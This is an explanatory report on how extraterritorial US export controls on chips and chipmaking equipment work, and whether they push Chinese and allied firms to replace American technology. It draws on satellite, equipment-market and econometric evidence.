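# Do Extraterritorial US Export Controls Drive Foreign Firms to Design American Technology Out?

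## How do US export rules reach foreign products, and why might firms respond by avoiding American parts?

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. States normally apply them to exports from their own territory. The United States also applies its controls to some goods that foreign companies make in foreign factories and sell to foreign customers. Since 2020, it has used this extraterritorial reach to keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. Critics argue that this gives foreign companies a reason to remove American parts, software, tools and staff from their supply chains, a process known as de-Americanization. Supporters answer that China had set out to do this anyway, and that any added effect of the controls is small or worth accepting.

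The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. A product within the agency's jurisdiction is "subject to" the regulations, but whether its seller needs a licence depends on the kind of product, the destination and the customer. A foreign-made product can come under US jurisdiction because it contains American parts (the de minimis rule) or because its producer used American technology to make it (the foreign direct product rule).

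### American parts inside the product

As of April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets the thresholds. Under this rule, a foreign-made product bound for most countries, including China, stays outside US jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up 25 percent or less of its value. The limit is 10 percent for a few heavily restricted destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, and zero for certain products.

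An American part counts as controlled content only if it would itself need a licence to go to the same destination, so a machine could be half American by value and contain no controlled parts. The manufacturer divides the market price of the controlled parts by the market price of the finished product. The calculation leaves out controls that apply only because of who the customer is, including those of the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence. It also leaves out know-how used to design or make a product, because this technology is not treated as part of the product.

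These thresholds were a concession to foreign manufacturers. Before March 1987, any American content, however small, brought a foreign product under the regulations, and allied governments objected strenuously. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *De Minimis U.S. Content in Foreign Made Items* (2008) reports that the agency introduced the thresholds to ease this trade dispute. The same document simplified the calculation, partly on the grounds that a heavier compliance burden increases the incentive to buy parts elsewhere. The agency wrote that lighter rules might reduce the pressure to "design out" American items. The agency therefore accepted in 2008 that export rules tend to push firms away from American parts, as critics of the chip controls argue, but it did not estimate the size of the effect.

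### American technology behind the product

The foreign direct product rule can cover an item that contains no American parts. Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items* (2022), a law firm's guide to the rule, dates the original version to May 1959. That version applied to goods going to particular countries if they were controlled for national security reasons and were the direct product of sensitive American technology or of a plant built with it. BIS added a version for military items in 2013 and one for commercial satellites in 2014.

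All of these versions applied only to foreign items of a controlled type. In May 2019, BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List, which required suppliers to seek licences for anything subject to the regulations. A chip made abroad with little controlled American content was generally not subject to them. In May 2020, in a rule printed in the Federal Register (2020), BIS dropped the item-type requirement for Huawei and considered only how the foreign item was made and where it was going. The rule covered chip designs that Huawei produced with controlled American design software, and chips that a foreign factory made to a Huawei design using equipment that was the product of American technology.

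The control did not yet cover chips designed by other companies. In August 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended it to any item made with the specified technology or equipment if the item would go into a Huawei product or if Huawei was a party to the sale.

The rule's definitions are broad. They cover equipment that is essential to production, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts equipment used at any stage, including testing. According to the BIS question-and-answer page, *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, unfinished wafers are covered too. Akin Gump describe an extreme case in which a foreign company makes a consumer product abroad from a foreign design, with no American content and on foreign-built machines. The product can still require a US licence if those machines derive directly from American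 technology and Huawei is involved in the sale. The rule has some limit, since "direct product" means the immediate result of using a technology, and a chain with independent foreign technology in the middle may fall outside it.

In October 2022 BIS used the same method to restrict a whole country's access to a class of goods. It added one version of the rule for advanced computing chips and another for items destined for supercomputers in China. Most of the chips came from factories outside the United States, so a control on American exports alone would not have covered them. The rule could reach them because, according to the legal note *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, every high-end chip in the world has some direct or indirect connection to the United States.

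Foreign chipmaking equipment remained a gap in the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that Chinese buyers had kept buying foreign tools made with American technology or containing components made with it. The December 2024 rule therefore extended US jurisdiction to specified advanced tools bound for China or other countries under a US arms embargo, and to a broader range of equipment bound for particular chip producers that BIS had marked on the Entity List. By April 2026, the regulation also covered this broader range when it was bound for unlisted Chinese plants that make advanced logic or memory chips.

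The rule now reached one step further back along the supply chain, so a tool qualified if it merely contained a chip that a foreign factory had made on American-derived equipment. BIS judged such equipment so common in chip factories that exporters should presume any chip qualifies until they have shown otherwise. Packaging and testing a chip count as making it. The same month's controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need, worked similarly. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* notes that they bind Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix because both make all their chips with American equipment.

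Teter, in *Out of Control*, a 2026 comment in the *Chicago Journal of International Law*, likens this logic to contamination, since a product can fall under American jurisdiction because of tools used far back in its history. Teter also warns of growing international hesitancy to rely on American products. The comment is wrong to treat all the Entity List versions as having no limit on product type. The Huawei version has none, but the December 2024 version for listed chip producers covers only specified kinds of chipmaking equipment.

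### A worked example

Suppose a company in a country without an exemption (BIS exempts several allies) sells a $5 million chipmaking tool to a customer in China. The tool is of a type on the advanced list and contains $1 million of controlled American parts, or 20 percent of its value, including some chips.

| Tool | Controlled American content | Rule applied | Under US jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
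| Original design | 20 percent | De minimis, 25 percent threshold | No |
| Original design | 20 percent | De minimis, zero threshold | Yes |
| American parts replaced, but a controller chip made abroad with American tools remains | None | Foreign direct product rule | Yes |
| The same, with a controller chip from a factory free of American-derived equipment | None | Foreign direct product rule | No, if nothing else links the tool to American technology |

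Under the 25 percent threshold, the company could add another 250,000 dollars of controlled parts, or cut its price to 4 million dollars, without exceeding the limit. A zero threshold leaves no such room, but for most listed chipmaking tools it applies only if the tool contains an American chip of a listed kind. If the parts rule were the only one, the company could return to the 25 percent threshold by replacing its American chips, while keeping its American pumps and valves.

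Under the foreign direct product rule, the tool would still be covered if the company used a substitute chip from Taiwan or Japan, even one that cost 20 dollars, four millionths of the tool's price. To avoid the rule, the company would have to find a chip fabricated, packaged and tested without relevant American-derived equipment. It would also have to check whether its own plant or the technology in the tool separately brought the tool under the rule.

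### What a wider rule does to the incentive

In *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, distinguishes two ways firms escape US export controls. Design-out means replacing an American technology with an equivalent from another supplier, domestic or foreign, as when a toolmaker swaps an American valve for a German one. Design-around means developing a different technology that makes the American one unnecessary, as when a chip company that lacks the equipment to make an advanced chip stacks and connects several older chips to approach its performance.

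Either is commercially worthwhile when the profit a company expects to lose to the controls over a product's life (*V*) exceeds the cost of removing American technology (*C*), including engineering, new qualification tests and any loss of performance. A wider rule raises *V* by putting more sales at risk, but it also raises *C* because there is more to remove, and the wording of the rules does not determine which rises faster.

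A firm's response depends on whether replacing some of its American parts changes its legal position, as well as on how much the rule covers. Had the tool in the example held 1.5 million dollars of controlled parts, or 30 percent, the company could have met the 25 percent threshold by replacing 250,000 dollars' worth. That change is cheap, and American suppliers lose only part of their business. Under the December 2024 rule, the company in the third row of the table has given up a million dollars of American parts without changing its legal position. Until a suitable chip made without American tools is available, it might as well keep buying American parts. A very broad rule can therefore weaken an ordinary foreign toolmaker's immediate reason to avoid American parts, even as it strengthens the wish to be rid of the whole system.

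By contrast, a Chinese chipmaker that cannot get the tool needs a substitute, and the legal status of the parts inside is secondary. Its *V* may be most of its future business, and its government may be willing to pay much of *C*. Once a factory free of American equipment exists, other companies that would never have paid to build it can buy its output.

### Why chokepoints invite alternatives

Political scientists and economists have made the general argument without relying on chips. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observe that global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and institutions able to use that authority, can gather information from the hub's traffic or cut others off. Farrell and Newman call this second power the chokepoint effect. When a state uses it, other states learn that their dependence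 is dangerous, which gives them a reason to route around the hub or build another. The concentration that makes the hub powerful also makes this hard, because a newcomer starts without the hub's users and scale. Their main cases were financial messaging and internet data, so the argument needs some adapting for chipmaking, which depends on physical machines and accumulated manufacturing skill.

Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger formally modeled a similar idea in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024). In the model, a dominant country can threaten to suspend trade or finance. Other countries foresee the threat and can make themselves less dependent beforehand, for instance by supporting domestic suppliers, but they give up some of the gains from trade. Each country weighs its own security against its own economic losses and ignores how its withdrawal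 makes the shared system less useful to everyone else. Without coordination, countries therefore fragment the world economy more than is good for them.

One result in the model bears directly on design-out: power rises disproportionately as the dominant country approaches control of the whole supply. The arithmetic of a standard demand function shows why. If a share *s* of a buyer's spending on some input goes to the dominant country, and σ measures how easily the buyer can switch among sources, losing that country's supply multiplies the cost of the input by

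(1 − *s*)^(−1/(σ − 1)).

If σ = 3, a cut-off multiplies the cost by about 4.5 at a share of 95 percent and by 2.2 at 80 percent. The same 15-point drop in share from 50 to 35 percent only lowers the multiple from 1.4 to 1.2. The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern holds generally: when one supplier has a near-monopoly, the first modest alternative does the most to reduce the harm of losing that supplier. A target therefore has reason to pay for an inferior second source that no ordinary customer would choose.

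A buyer that cuts its dependence from 95 to 80 percent has greatly reduced its exposure to a cut-off, but American jurisdiction does not shrink in the same way, because every tool with one American-derived chip in it remains covered. The model explains well why a targeted country would invest in alternatives. It is less useful for explaining the behavior of a German or Korean supplier, whose problem is whether it may lawfully ship.

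### The "ITAR-free" satellite

People who expect the chip controls to backfire usually cite commercial satellites. In 1999, after inquiries into help that American manufacturers had given China following rocket failures, Congress placed commercial satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the stricter US rules for military goods. ITAR has no de minimis threshold, so a European satellite with even one controlled American component needed US approval for export, which in practice ruled out a launch on a Chinese rocket. The French-Italian manufacturer now called Thales Alenia Space responded by building satellites it advertised as "ITAR-free", and from the mid-2000s Chinese rockets launched several of them for operators in China, Indonesia and Europe.

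The American share of commercial satellite manufacturing did fall. Commonly quoted estimates put it between 60 and 85 percent in the late 1990s, and between 25 and 50 percent by the mid-2000s. These ranges are too wide to treat as precise. Some estimates count revenue and others count orders, and in a market of perhaps twenty large satellites a year, a few contracts can change the result by many percentage points.

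Other factors also affected American satellite sales in these years. The late 1990s were an unusually good time for American manufacturers, partly because they were building the large Iridium and Globalstar telephone constellations, so comparisons that begin there exaggerate the later decline. The telecommunications crash then cut orders, while European manufacturers merged into larger companies and used public money to develop new satellite designs. American companies probably did lose sales because of ITAR, since a foreign buyer could avoid months of licensing by choosing a European builder. But a European-built satellite could still contain American parts. The ITAR-free line came from one manufacturer and included fewer than a dozen satellites, too few to account for most of the lost market share.

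The line was not entirely free of American parts either. In 2013 the State Department reached a settlement with Aeroflex, an American maker of radiation-resistant electronics, over unlicensed exports. Thales Alenia Space said that American suppliers had wrongly assured it that their components were outside ITAR. It gave up the product because of these components, which were specialised chips. A satellite it was building for Turkmenistan flew in 2015 on an American rocket instead of the Chinese one originally planned. The episode is good evidence that strict controls create demand for products without American content, but much weaker evidence that manufacturers can supply them.

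In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce Department's regulations. For sales to most of the world, the ordinary thresholds for American content replaced the rule that any American part brought a foreign satellite under US controls. Those thresholds were not extended to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, under the regulation in force in April 2026, most controlled American satellite components, in any amount, still bring a foreign satellite bound for China under US controls.

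Satellites differ from chips in several ways. ITAR applied to controlled parts, so a manufacturer that removed them all escaped the rules, whereas the foreign direct product rule also takes into account the machines used to make a part. ITAR burdened sales to every country, including allies, so a European builder had a reason to avoid American components even in a satellite for a European customer. The chipmaking equipment rules concentrate on China and a few other destinations. In 1999 Europe also had manufacturers of complete satellites and an established component industry, while an advanced chip factory needs many kinds of specialised machine, and American companies are among the leading makers of several of them. These differences make the US rules harder to escape for chips than they were for satellites. But firms have more to gain from escaping them, because China buys tens of billions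 of dollars of chipmaking equipment a year, whereas the ITAR-free satellite made only a handful of launches possible.

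## Are Chinese firms replacing American technology, and did the controls cause it?

Chinese chipmakers are replacing foreign equipment quickly in some steps of production and hardly at all in others. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the Chinese share of world sales in 2025 at 12.6 percent for polishing machines, 10.2 percent for etching and cleaning tools, and 9.8 percent for deposition tools. In lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern, it was 0.2 percent. The Chinese share of deposition tools rose by 2.4 percentage points in a year. The share of ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity, rose by 2.8 points after five years of decline. Chinese firms lost some market share in every major category of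 assembly, testing and packaging tools.

The share is much higher inside China's own chip factories. Jiwei, a Chinese semiconductor analysis firm, calculated that domestic tools made up about 23 percent of Chinese chipmakers' spending on new equipment in 2025. By its count, they also made up 35 percent of the tools installed in Chinese plants, up from 25 percent a year earlier. Lee (2026), in the Korean-language *One in Three Tools at Chinese Chip Plants Is "Made in China"*, reports these figures and adds that the plants are first adopting the domestic tools that are easiest to develop.

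Chinese toolmakers have a smaller share of the world market than of the Chinese market because they sell mostly at home. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by CSIS, found that in 2023 they supplied 3.2 percent of chipmaking equipment worldwide by value and 9.6 percent of the equipment bought in China, a ratio of one to three. At that ratio, CSET's world share of 10.2 percent for etching and cleaning would correspond to roughly 30 percent of Chinese purchases, and its figure for lithography to less than 1 percent.

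The gap between 23 and 35 percent comes largely from price. A lithography machine costs far more than a cleaning machine, so a plant can have many Chinese tools and still spend most of its budget abroad. If both figures described the same year's machines, the average Chinese tool would have cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. However, Lee describes the 35 percent as a count of equipment already in the plants, and a ten-point rise in such a count in one year is surprisingly large, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact number. Even if every machine added in 2025 had been Chinese, the total number of machines would have had to grow by 15 percent to produce that rise, unless the plants also scrapped foreign ones.

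### Required purchases and new plants

Some of this buying is compulsory. *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), a Reuters story published by Daily Sabah, reports that Chinese officials require chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity to show that at least half of the equipment will be Chinese. The government has not published the requirement, and Reuters relied on three unnamed people. They said officials usually reject applications below the threshold but relax it for advanced production lines where domestic tools are not fully available. The requirement also covers equipment that American, Japanese, Korean and European companies are still allowed to sell to China.

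Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory, plans to exceed the minimum. Slightly more than half the equipment in its third plant, due to open in 2026, is Chinese. For a fourth plant in Wuhan, the company wants at least 60 percent and possibly 70, according to Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026), a Brazilian account of another Reuters report. Construction should begin in 2027, but YMTC had placed no formal orders as of November 2026, so the 70 percent is still an intention. Suppliers are also moving closer. TechNode's *Yangtze Memory's Wuhan semiconductor ecosystem expands with 17 companies* (2026) reports that 17 chip-industry companies signed agreements in August for projects in the city worth 6 billion yuan. The fourth plant will make YMTC's most advanced chips, with more than 300 layers of memory cells,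 but the company's advanced memory still depends on foreign equipment, according to Li's *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (2026).

Lithography remains the widest gap. The most advanced machines China can still buy use immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which prints patterns by shining light through a film of water. The Dutch company ASML has long dominated the market for these machines. In July 2026 an unnamed source told Reuters that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023, had begun producing a Chinese version (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). The story also cites plans for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with the first going to leading Chinese chipmakers.

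The same source said that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JPMorgan Chase similarly said that a factory needs accuracy, speed and reliability over thousands of wafers, and that a handful of machines is not enough to demonstrate any of these. Chinese chipmakers are still buying from ASML, which earned about 16 percent of its net sales in China in the first half of 2026. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reports that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), an older Chinese lithography company, says more than 90 percent of the key components in its wafer-printing systems are domestic. That is the company's own count, and the remaining components may well be the hardest to replace.

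### Foreign tools and American tools

The foreign share of Chinese purchases can fall without the American share falling. A Chinese lithography machine takes a sale from ASML, a Dutch firm. Analysts cited by Daily Sabah estimate that China now meets about half of its own needs for cleaning equipment and for equipment that strips off photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, but Japanese firms used to dominate that market. American companies can also lose business while the foreign share stays the same, if a Chinese chipmaker switches from an American supplier to a Japanese one.

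In etching, American sales are more directly at risk. Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan used to supply most of the advanced etching tools in China. Two Chinese companies, Naura and Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC), are now taking some of their business. By late 2025 Naura was testing its etching tools on a 7-nanometre production line at SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, after deploying others on the older 14-nanometre process.

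The market for chip-design software has changed more slowly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) has published a series of papers on design-out, several of them titled *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*. In the paper on design software, Reinsch and Junusova find that the United States still dominates, though its market share is slowly declining. They rank design-out below workforce problems and weak enforcement as a threat to American economic security in this part of the industry. Applied Materials, Onto Innovation and an association of design-software companies paid for the paper.

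### What the controls added

The series is more emphatic about chipmaking equipment. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue that the US controls have "turbocharged" Chinese efforts to do without American tools. In their account, Chinese chipmakers came to see American companies as unreliable suppliers and switched to domestic firms and toolmakers in other countries, leaving the American companies with less revenue to spend on research. Two American equipment makers that stand to gain from narrower controls, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the paper.

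Allen, who also works at CSIS and had funding from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, disagrees about the cause. China made self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology an official goal in its science plan of 2006. A technical roadmap of September 2015 then set targets for equipment:

- Chinese suppliers were to provide half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre processes before 2020, and 30 percent for the more advanced 20- to 14-nanometre processes before 2025.
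- Chinese firms were to build immersion DUV machines before 2025, and machines using extreme ultraviolet light, the most advanced kind, before 2030.

The state backed these targets with money. Its main chip investment fund, the "Big Fund", invested in AMEC in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. The targets and the funding both came before the October 2022 controls. The targets also came before April 2018, when the United States began its current series of chip restrictions by cutting off the telecommunications company ZTE from American chips.

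These documents settle the question of intent, but China was far behind on the equipment targets. By Allen's figures, Chinese firms supplied 10 to 15 percent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, nearly all of it for older processes. The immersion DUV machine arrived in 2026, after its deadline. One reason may be that Chinese chipmakers did not want the domestic tools. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC and other plants used to prefer American equipment and "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" until the restrictions of 2023 left them no choice. If that is right, the controls brought customers to suppliers that subsidies had created. Besides revenue, customers give a new toolmaker working production lines on which to find and fix faults in its machines.

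That is one person's recollection, but others in the industry share the view. Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) reports that insiders think the restrictions sped up the growth of Chinese toolmakers. They also describe much waste, with around ten companies developing lithography machines, more than twenty competing in some other categories, and frequent price wars. In at least one case, the link is direct. After the 2023 restrictions, Lam Research could no longer service some of its machines in China, so Naura developed its own electrostatic chucks, which hold wafers in place, to replace the worn ones.

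Allen's second argument is that the boom in Chinese toolmakers' research spending began before the controls. Spending at the eight largest listed toolmakers grew very fast from 2015 onwards, both before and after the controls, though growth slowed somewhat after 2021. The controls therefore cannot have started the boom, but the data do not measure how much they added to it. The slowdown is harder to interpret. Growth rates tend to fall as companies get larger, and Allen offers two further explanations. The rules of 2022 and 2023 may have held Chinese toolmakers back by cutting off foreign parts and expertise, or Chinese chipmakers may have bought so many foreign machines in advance that they temporarily needed fewer domestic ones. The data also omit SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, and they include Naura's battery and solar business.

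His third argument is a comparison with solar cells and electric cars. The United States put no export controls on the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both the cells and the machines. Tesla built up a network of suppliers for its Shanghai factory, which now gets more than 95 percent of its parts locally. Those suppliers also sell to Tesla's Chinese competitors. Chinese firms do not need an embargo to replace foreign technology, and open trade can sometimes help them do it faster.

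The comparison is less helpful for estimating the effect of controls on chips. Chinese policy succeeded in solar cells and electric cars, but years of subsidy had achieved much less in chipmaking equipment. Allen attributes the difference to the greater complexity of chipmaking equipment. But if complexity kept Chinese chipmakers buying from foreign suppliers, losing those suppliers could have a larger effect in chips than it would have had in solar cells. Allen also notes that China has made the most progress in parts of the chip industry that US controls targeted less forcefully. That pattern would appear even if controls did encourage substitution, because the United States has tended to restrict what China finds hardest to make.

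The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Allen accepts that the ZTE case made a "massive impression" in China and that the controls made both the government and companies want domestic equipment more. He objects that wanting the equipment is not enough to produce it. Reinsch and colleagues argue that Chinese toolmakers had lacked customers willing to buy local tools, while Allen puts more weight on technical skill and foreign help. Recent evidence favors Reinsch and colleagues on simpler tools, where buyers have switched and domestic sales have grown, but it favors Allen on lithography, where China has made development a national priority and spent billions of yuan but so far has a machine that still needs testing.

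Part of the recent growth has causes other than export controls. Chen (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*, attributes it to AI investment and new memory factories as well as to import substitution. Lee mentions a worldwide shortage of chipmaking tools that has sent Chinese buyers to local suppliers. The requirement to buy half of all new equipment at home is also hard to attribute to one cause. It came after the US restrictions, but half was already the target for older processes in 2015.

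### YMTC's campaign of 2019

YMTC began removing American technology before any significant US export controls applied to it, in preparation for controls it expected later. Allen cites a Nikkei Asia report that the company started a full de-Americanization campaign in 2019, with more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers working on it full time. YMTC also formed several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers.

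Allen counts the campaign as evidence that the controls strengthened Chinese firms' desire for local tools, and it also weakens his argument from timing. YMTC had seen the United States cut off ZTE in 2018, and Huawei was added to the Entity List in May 2019. If restrictions on one company lead another to change suppliers, some of the growth "before the controls" was a response to earlier restrictions. A comparison that starts in October 2022 would miss that response. The campaign also limits what the United States could gain by relaxing its rules, since a company that changed suppliers for fear of being cut off would need some assurance that the rules would not return.

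### The 2007 "China Rule"

An older and smaller set of controls allows a more careful test. In June 2007 BIS began to require licences for certain civilian goods with military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were going to a military user in China. Many American companies could not tell which Chinese customers had military ties and stopped selling to any they were unsure about. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bases its test on how BIS drew up the list. The draft list covered 77 product categories, and after public comments BIS removed 18 and controlled the other 59.

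The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only products from the 18 that BIS dropped. They estimated the effect of the rule as

(change among importers of controlled goods) − (change among importers of dropped goods).

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the general rise in Chinese research spending. The calculation also adjusts for each firm's location, earlier growth and earlier research. The data cover 2000 to 2013.

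| Outcome | Change relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Importers' purchases of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5 percent |
| Importers' purchases of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4 percent |
| Importers' research spending | +49.1 percent |
| Importers' patent applications | +41.3 percent |
| Domestic suppliers' patent applications related to controlled goods | +361 percent |

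Imports from the whole world fell by more than half, so firms cannot simply have switched to European or Japanese sellers. They did more research and applied for patents in both the controlled fields and unrelated ones. Their Chinese suppliers seem to have done more to replace the lost goods, since the suppliers' extra patents were concentrated in the controlled technologies. The increase was 361 percent, but from a very low base. Each supplier filed an average of 0.07 more applications a year, a rise from about two to about nine for every hundred suppliers.

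When the researchers matched each affected firm with a very similar one, the increase in patenting remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. BIS chose which 18 products to drop by considering their military value, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold them, so the two groups of importers may have differed from the start. The supplier result has a more serious weakness. The tax records that link suppliers to customers begin in 2014, and the researchers applied those links to earlier years. Some suppliers might have won their customers because they started patenting in a controlled technology after 2007, which would exaggerate the effect.

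Liu and colleagues nevertheless provide the best evidence that US controls can cause Chinese firms to innovate more, though it is uncertain how far their findings apply to today's chip rules. Patents do not show that a firm could manufacture a working substitute, and the study did not test whether the new research made firms more productive. Affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent relative to the comparison group. The 2007 rule also restricted only particular goods for particular users, so most Chinese firms could keep buying other American machines, parts and advice while they developed replacements. The current rules also restrict many of these, along with foreign-made tools, so Chinese toolmakers have a stronger reason to innovate but fewer means to do it.

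Economists could not easily repeat the study for the current controls either. In 2007 some importers escaped the rule because BIS had taken their products off the list, so they could serve as a comparison group. Chinese chipmakers outside today's strictest rules would make a poor comparison group because they too have reason to prepare for those rules, as YMTC did, and the government is pressing them to buy Chinese equipment anyway.

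## Are firms in allied countries removing American technology?

Critics of the controls often group together three ways the United States can lose business. A foreign toolmaker may take a sale from an American competitor, an American company may move production abroad, or a foreign company may redesign its product to contain no American technology. Any of these can reduce American revenue or jobs, but only the redesign is design-out by an allied firm.

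### Sales lost to foreign competitors

SEMI (2020), a trade association for the electronics manufacturing industry, estimated that the first Huawei rule, which BIS issued in May 2020, had already cost $17 million in sales of American goods to firms unrelated to Huawei. The rule gave any factory that hoped to make Huawei's chips a reason to avoid American machines.

SEMI did not explain how it arrived at the figure, and it represents the industry that lost the sales. The sum was also small relative to the industry's revenue. SEMI gave the figure in comments on July 14, two months after the rule, which implies a loss of about $100 million a year. The three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, had combined revenue of about $33 billion in their 2020 financial years.

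These companies went on to sell much more to China. In his paper for CSIS, Allen found that their Chinese revenue grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. ASML and two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, also did better in China than in the rest of the world. Allen attributes this to Chinese chipmakers stockpiling foreign machines before the next round of controls. Customers who stockpile may already intend to change suppliers, so these sales are weak evidence that American companies will keep their Chinese customers.

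Foreign companies have a clearer advantage in servicing. US rules bar the three American companies from servicing equipment in Chinese plants that make advanced chips, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. ASML and Tokyo Electron may still service equipment there. This gives Chinese chipmakers a reason to prefer a Japanese etching machine, which its maker can still repair. Tokyo Electron benefits from the difference between US and Japanese rules without having to remove American parts from its machines.

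### American machines from foreign factories

Allen's paper for CSIS also compares the three American companies' equipment sales in China with total US exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016, 1.6 times in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. If the three companies had made all those exports, they would have shipped about 90 percent of their Chinese sales from the United States in 2016, just over 60 percent in 2021 and about a third in 2024. The true shares were probably a little lower, because the export data include other companies' shipments. The comparison also cannot show how much of the change came from building machines abroad rather than sending American-built machines through other countries.

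Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way around controls that applied only to exports from US soil. In 2020 KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors that the company had factories in California, Israel and Singapore, and that he understood a new rule to affect only the tools from California. KLA and Applied Materials have since committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam has built its largest factory in Malaysia. Companies also move production for commercial reasons, such as lower costs and nearby customers. The ratio had already reached 1.5 in 2020, before most of the equipment controls.

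Controls on exports from US soil give a company an incentive to build the same machine abroad. The extraterritorial rules did not create this incentive, because the foreign direct product rule can apply wherever the company builds the machine. A machine built abroad for this reason keeps its American technology, so the United States mainly loses factory work.

### Redesigns by allied companies

Some Chinese customers ask their suppliers for a limited form of de-Americanization. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese buyers were requiring both American and foreign equipment companies to remove US citizens from their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States. A toolmaker can meet both demands without changing anything inside its machines. Since October 2022, US rules have restricted the help that American citizens and permanent residents may give to advanced chip plants in China,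 even when they work for a foreign company. Keeping Americans off a contract reduces the risk that these rules will interrupt it. CSIS does not estimate how common the demands are.

Evidence about the machines themselves is less direct. Allen quotes a Japanese executive who planned to "develop duplicate supply chains", one for an American-led bloc and one for a Chinese-led bloc. In 2020 SEMI predicted that the Huawei rules would lead customers outside the United States to call for American technology to be designed out. Allen gives no example, comparable to the ITAR-free satellite, of an allied machine redesigned to exclude American technology. However, a toolmaker might keep such a redesign quiet if it also wanted American customers and the goodwill of the US government.

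### Why American parts are hard to remove

American technology is difficult to remove from ASML's machines. An immersion DUV machine prints with pulses of ultraviolet light from an excimer laser. ChinaTalk names two suppliers of these lasers, Gigaphoton of Japan and Cymer, which ASML owns. Cymer builds its light sources in San Diego. The lasers also wear out, so a machine needs replacements for as long as a factory uses it.

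ASML could in principle buy all its DUV lasers from Gigaphoton. That would shift business from its own subsidiary to a competitor, and Gigaphoton would need enough capacity to supply both new machines and replacements. Chipmakers would also want to test the changed machines before using them in production. Even then, the machine's controller chips could keep it subject to the foreign direct product rule.

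Even if ASML removed American technology from its DUV machines, the US government could still put pressure on the more advanced part of its business. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which it has never shipped to China, also use light sources from San Diego, and Gigaphoton does not sell a substitute. Tokyo Electron's etching tools also rely on American technology, according to ChinaTalk.

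The market for a redesigned machine would be limited. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China. If the company built a separate version for China, it would have to recover the cost from those sales alone. If it changed every machine, customers in Taiwan, Korea and the United States would have to run new tests, even though they have no reason to avoid American parts.

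### Exemptions for allied countries

Allied toolmakers have also had little legal reason to redesign their equipment. When BIS extended its jurisdiction over foreign chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted shipments from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. After negotiations with the United States, both countries had introduced controls comparable but not identical to the American ones. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not exempt.

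If the maker of the $5 million tool in the earlier example, which contains $1 million of controlled American parts, ships it from the Netherlands, the December 2024 rule requires no US licence, so the maker gains no licensing advantage by removing those parts. The Dutch government may still require a licence, but its controls depend on what the tool can do, not where its parts come from. The same tool shipped from South Korea may need a US licence, so a Korean toolmaker has a stronger motive to design out American parts than a Dutch or Japanese one.

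The exemptions did not cover Singapore, Malaysia or Israel, where KLA, Applied Materials and Lam had built up production. American toolmakers could therefore no longer avoid the controls by shipping listed machines from those countries.

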